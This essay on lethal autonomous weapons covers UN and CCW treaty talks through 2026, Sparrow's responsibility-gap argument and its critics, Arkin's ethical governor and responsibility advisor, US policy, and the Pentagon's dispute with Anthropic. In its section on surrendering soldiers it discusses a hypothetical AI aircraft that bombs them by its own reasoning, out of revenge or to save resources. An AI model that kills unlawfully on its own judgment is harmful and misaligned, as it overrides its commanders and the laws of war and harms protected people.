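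The complaint could also apply to almost any safety research. Seat belts make driving more acceptable, but few people would call that a reason not to invent them. The comparison was unfair to the critics in 2006, because people already had cars and hardly anyone had an autonomous weapon that hunted people. It is fairer now, since Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International says in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that there are more and more reports of armies testing and deploying autonomous weapons. If those reports are right, a governor might restrain weapons that would exist with or without it. The complaint still holds against officials who cite a future robot as a reason not to regulate present ones.

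### Treaty talks from 2014 to 2025

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The members first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014 and later handed the subject to a group of government experts. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them.

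At the convention's review conference in December 2021, for the first time, a majority of members wanted limits on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and the conference ended with only a vague statement about considering possible measures.

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but do not bind anyone. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject that December. It passed another in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). It passed a third in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's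 *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to negotiate rules. There were 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. Several military powers voted differently from 2023, for which Computer Weekly lists the countries that opposed the first resolution or abstained:

| Country | Committee vote in 2023 | Committee vote in October 2026 |
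|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained |

The two resolutions had different aims. In 2023 the committee mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views, which a government could easily support while opposing negotiations. Still, the American vote is part of a wider change, since in 2025 the United States also opposed a separate resolution on military uses of AI.

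China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls calculated ambiguity.

### The Geneva meetings of 2026

The government experts finished their work in early September 2026. All 128 member states accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons and lists elements for a possible agreement, but they did not decide whether that agreement would be binding. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaign groups criticised leading countries for stalling.

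According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. That requirement came closest to meeting the demand that someone who can refuse should make the decision.

The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty, which they hoped to finish within a year. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered that countries can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

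Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It had been trying to keep the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine, and its procedural objections forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings. The members finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead.

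The government experts now have until 2028 to write that instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About a hundred countries wanted a binding treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept, but neither country wanted binding rules. Israel, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey didn't want them either. A month earlier, France had joined 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", so even governments that accept the principle may not want a treaty to enforce it. RBC-Ukraine reported that China and Ukraine were willing to support a new protocol.

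Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The ICRC regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate one, and Guterres's 2026 deadline will pass without a treaty.

Campaigners may now ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, since Russia could not block them there by itself. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines also gave up on consensus and wrote their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still made mines much less acceptable. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

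## Who answers when a robot kills unlawfully

Bryson holds that people are always responsible for what a robot does. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that this would not be true of some future weapons. If a weapon really chose its own actions, there might be nobody it would be fair to blame for an unlawful killing, so he concluded that it would be wrong for any army to use such a weapon.

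### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagined a military aircraft under the control of an advanced AI. A column of enemy soldiers has laid down its weapons and clearly wants to surrender, but the aircraft bombs the men anyway. The sensors work, the orders are clear, and the AI understands the situation. It also has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps that it wants revenge for robots the enemy destroyed. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom they should charge here.

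A robot's programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the robot might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk by using it. A robot that learns from experience may do things its programmers could not predict or control. Blaming them for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is the more natural choice. Armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepted this for existing weapons. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's order determines what happens, and Sparrow thought that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer.

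The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but Sparrow thought none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would have the moral standing of a person. Sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, because the army would have to care about its death as it does about a soldier's.

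Sparrow's last premise is that somebody must be able to answer for the deaths in a war. He wrote that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone taking responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepted that nobody is to blame for some accidents, and ruled out only weapons that make it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible.

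One way to keep a person answerable for unlawful killings is to require a person to approve every attack. When Sparrow contacted the manager of the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, the manager quickly insisted that a person would approve each one. Sparrow expected this to change because air combat is becoming too fast for people, an enemy can jam the link between a robot and its operator, and once one country drops the requirement, its rivals will want to drop it too.

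### Whether the commander is already responsible

Sparrow's argument about the commander is the easiest to attack. Someone who releases a tiger in a crowded market is plainly responsible for the deaths, even though he does not choose whom it kills. An officer who sends an unpredictable weapon to a place where soldiers may be surrendering is responsible for risking their lives. He is not innocent, though his wrong differs from that of a pilot who bombs prisoners on purpose, and he may deserve a lighter sentence.

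Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand enough to deserve punishment. The comparison also helps his critics. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The judges did not need to decide who was to blame for each killing by the children, because using the children was itself a crime. Governments could likewise make it a crime to use an autonomous weapon recklessly.

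It is harder to blame a careful officer. Suppose the aircraft has wrongly attacked surrendering soldiers only once in 10,000 realistic tests. The officer has read the results and has no reason to expect a surrender, so using the aircraft seems reasonable. If it then bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps nobody is at fault. That looks like the kind of accident Sparrow accepts, but if the army makes 100,000 such attacks, it can expect about ten of these massacres. His argument is strongest against a weapon that is safe enough for each officer to use in good conscience and that the army uses very often.

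The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) explains that a machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law requires for most serious crimes. It suggests that the person who switched the weapon on may be a better candidate for blame, but courts usually need proof of intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime. An officer who was merely careless might therefore go free even if most people would blame him.

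An army can also hold an officer accountable without claiming he is guilty. Navies often remove a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar proposed something similar for whoever deploys an autonomous weapon. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that finding somebody to hold accountable is not the same as finding somebody who deserves it. This is a good objection to imprisoning the officer, but it is much weaker if he only loses his command.

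### Machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 paper of that name by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He was writing about learning machines in general, not only weapons. If a machine changes its behaviour as it gains experience, its operator can no longer predict what it will do, so it seems unjust to hold the operator responsible. Matthias did not think this was true of machines that work from written facts and rules, because people can check what the machine has stored and correct it.

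By that standard, Arkin's ethical governor creates no gap. If it permits an attack on a mosque because the mosque was missing from the map, investigators can find the mistake and the person who made it. Arkin and colleagues, who cited Matthias, complained that Sparrow had overlooked that rules could be built into the robot.

But the governor depends on other software to identify the target, and engineers now usually train such software on examples. It might mistake a man raising his hands for a man raising a rifle, and nobody could trace the mistake to a line of code. Engineers can reduce the problem by stopping all learning before the mission, so that the army can test the same version it will use. A commander would learn from the tests how often the software makes mistakes, but not which mistake it will make next. He can fairly be held responsible for using software with a known error rate,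 which is about as much as armies ask of an officer who fires artillery.

Nothing like Sparrow's vengeful aircraft exists. He wrote that weapons in use in 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and *Warfare* describes today's autonomous weapons as tools. His argument therefore does not rule out most of the weapons that armies have or are about to buy.

Another of his examples, closer to current practice, is cockpit software that researchers were developing to sort radar signals and show the pilot an icon for each friend or enemy. The pilot decides whether to fire but has to trust the icons. If the software labels an ally as an enemy and the pilot fires, it is still unclear who is to blame, even though a human made the decision. The same question arises for any officer who approves targets from a computer's list.

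### Whether somebody has to be guilty

Sparrow considered the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time. Even if none of them deserves all the blame, several people may each deserve some, as with the Army researchers' imaginary driverless truck. Dividing blame is risky because each person can blame the others. That is a reason to investigate thoroughly, but it does not show that nobody is responsible.

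In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, the Swedish computer scientist Thomas Hellström (2012) suggested that a whole society might share the responsibility, as it does for road traffic. People know that a higher speed limit will cause some deaths, but they rarely blame whoever set it, because they think the roads are worth the risk. The comparison does not work well for war, because road users share the benefits and can vote on the rules, while the surrendering soldiers have agreed to nothing and gain nothing from the aircraft.

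Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller also treat the problem as one of engineering risk. If engineers correctly build a bridge to survive a once-in-500-years storm and a worse storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. They think an army may use autonomous weapons if the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and at as little risk as technology allows. On this view, nobody will be to blame for some killings. A civilian might reasonably accept that in return for being safer, but the conditions do not protect soldiers trying to surrender, who were the victims in Sparrow's example.

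International law also holds states responsible, as well as individuals. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died when the Vincennes shot down their airliner. It did not admit liability, and no member of the crew stood trial. The families received money and knew which country had killed their relatives, so they got part of what Sparrow thinks they were owed. But a payment from the US Treasury eight years later is unlikely to make other captains more careful.

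### What the operator signs

Arkin and colleagues agreed with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but thought engineers could solve the problem with a program, which they called the responsibility advisor. The operator logs in with his name and military identification number, chooses a mission that a superior has already approved, and then selects his orders. After each order that could make the robot fire, the program shows him real cases from the news and the laws that applied. He accepts responsibility by typing his name on the final screen.

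The operator can overrule the governor during the mission, but stopping an attack is much easier than forcing one:

| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block the attack | None | The robot holds its fire |
| Block the attack | Overrides, with a second person's authorisation | The robot can fire |
| Permit the attack | None | The robot can fire |
| Permit the attack | Overrides alone | The robot holds its fire |

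To force an attack, the operator has to read why each prohibition applies and check it off. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must then send a separate coded message. The team wanted the program to notify military lawyers and international authorities at once. Once overruled, the robot counts as an extension of the people who overruled it, and they take full responsibility. The team added that it might be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that the system could err only by not firing.

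One of the experimenters tested the advisor by posing as an inexperienced user and trying to set up two missions based on real events, the enemy funeral and the Apache attack that had troubled Arkin. The program displayed the right orders and prohibitions for both. This showed that the screens worked, but the team did not yet know whether people who used the advisor obeyed the laws of war more often than people who did not.

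The advisor establishes who is responsible for an override. Two named people have read that an attack is forbidden and ordered it anyway, so a prosecutor would have most of what he needed. The advisor is much less useful for assigning responsibility when the robot makes a mistake that nobody ordered. The operator has accepted an instruction such as "attack enemy convoys", but the screens do not show him how often the robot mistakes a line of refugees for a convoy.

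Typing his name also gives the operator no more control over the robot, and Sparrow thought it unfair to punish him because he lacked control. The signature mostly records who was on duty. It would be a stronger reason to hold him responsible if the program showed him the robot's error rates and he could refuse the mission without ruining his career.

### Whom people blame

Hellström thought people would increasingly blame robots, whatever philosophers say about it. He predicted that the blame would grow with a robot's "autonomous power", meaning how much it can do, sense and decide on its own. A landmine works without human help but has little autonomous power, because it can only explode when something sets it off. Few people would blame the mine, but they might blame a robot that received the order "Secure that hill" and worked out for itself how to do it.

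He compared this to the way people already divide responsibility in war. Politicians have many choices and bear much of the responsibility, while a soldier under strict orders has few and bears less. He expected people to treat robots more like soldiers if robots began to receive the vague orders that soldiers now get.

Some experiments support him. Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed computer science students about two imaginary cases, one in which a computer gave patients too much radiation and one in which a computer rejected qualified job applicants. Although the students knew how computers work, 21% held the computer morally responsible in both cases. Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds tested the effect of autonomy more directly with a delivery robot. One version asked a person to confirm part of the task, and the other proceeded without asking. People blamed the autonomous version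 more for errors.

In a 2012 experiment that The Gradient describes, people played a timed game with a humanoid robot called Robovie. They had to find seven objects, and the researchers had made sure that everyone would find more, but Robovie always insisted that they had found only five. Many players got annoyed and argued with it. Researchers in another room were controlling Robovie, but 71% of the players thought it was acting entirely by itself. 65% held it at least partly accountable for its mistake. Most people held a human fully accountable, and nobody held a vending machine accountable.

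These results and Arkin's own survey show that blaming machines is common. But the percentages do not show a trend over time, because the studies asked different questions about different machines. Robovie could talk and had shown the players round the room, so they may have blamed it because it seemed human. People might also be more careful about blaming a robot after a massacre than over a game.

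It matters to victims whether blaming a robot excuses the people involved. Hellström pointed out that it need not, since a general can be responsible for an order without making the soldier who obeys it innocent. Respondents to Arkin's survey still held people responsible too. But in an experiment by Hinds and colleagues, people working with a robot took more responsibility for their own work when the robot looked less human. Weapons designers could apply that finding by making a robot look and sound like equipment.

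Hellström wanted researchers to study people's habit of blaming robots so that designers could control it. He did not claim that people are right to blame them, so his prediction is compatible with Bryson's view and gives her more reason to worry.

### Whether robots could be punishable

The Gradient's essay instead accepts that people will blame robots and proposes building robots that deserve the blame. A robot that works among people will sometimes make mistakes, so it will need to learn from criticism, through a mechanism the essay calls "machine guilt". Like the guilt in Arkin's adaptor, machine guilt is not a feeling, but it also changes how the software will judge similar actions.

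The argument then depends on the purpose of blame, which is partly to tell a wrongdoer that he did wrong and to make him acknowledge it. On this view, a robot deserves blame if it can recognise criticism, admit its mistake and change. An army could disable or destroy the robot to condemn what it did. The essay admits that this is not strictly punishment if the robot cannot be harmed, but argues that it could still teach the robot and deter others. It counts the lack of pain as an advantage, because nobody has to suffer for the lesson.

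But if the aim of punishment is to correct the robot, engineers can do that directly, and the essay accepts that they might design robots that never need punishing. Punishment would then serve only to send a message to the victims. A widow whose husband died while surrendering would probably not be satisfied to hear that the enemy air force had updated its software. Sparrow had already written that relatives would not accept a machine's "suffering" if the word needed inverted commas.

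The proposal would also be convenient for governments, because scrapping an aircraft in public is much easier than putting a general on trial and could help to protect the general. The legal scholar John Danaher feared a different injustice, that people would find it unsatisfying to punish a robot and might punish an innocent programmer instead. Either way, a court would have to separate what satisfies the public from what each person deserves.

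The essay limits its claims to robots far more capable than any now in development. It also says that armies should not use a robot to make moral distinctions in war if it cannot recognise innocent people or learn from its mistakes.

### Where American policy puts the duty

US policy assigns responsibility to people. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, from November 2012, calls for human judgement over the use of force. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its stated purpose was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. It listed causes including human error, faulty code and enemy hacking. The directive therefore treats a wrongful attack as a failure by people or equipment, not as a crime by the weapon.

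The Department of Defense revised its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in January 2023. The official account, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), reported that the revision kept the duties of commanders and operators. The revised text requires "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the laws of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. With some exceptions, three senior officials must also approve any autonomous weapon.

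The directive's wording covers more people than the operator who types his name. But it does not establish who is criminally responsible, because it is a policy, not a criminal law. An officer may take all the care it requires and his weapon may still bomb prisoners.

The wording may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether a new version had appeared by December. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns that the update might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

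Other documents suggest that people will remain responsible but have less control. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, as Sparrow had predicted in 2007. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If the doctrine's forecast comes true, an officer could remain formally in charge of attacks that he has only a few seconds to stop.

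The military is also preparing to use many more of these machines. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry. A weapon that wrongly kills once in 10,000 attacks is a more serious problem when a command exists to produce such weapons in large numbers.

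### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how far a supplier can limit what the military does with its AI. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In March Hegseth designated the company a national security risk to the department's supply chain, shutting it out of military contracts.

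Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion from military contracts, The Straits Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

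The majority noted that Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude. It found the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Arkin had wanted a weapon that sometimes fails to engage, but he expected the military to write the rules, and in this case a company had written them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, welcomed the ruling because it meant "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

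Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

The Pentagon's position makes it harder for officials to blame the supplier later. Sparrow argued that programmers who warn an army about a weapon's limits pass the responsibility to whoever uses it anyway. If a company says its AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and the Pentagon insists on the right to use it in them, most of the blame for a predictable mistake should fall on the officials who insisted and the commanders who used it. The company would still be responsible for defects it hid.
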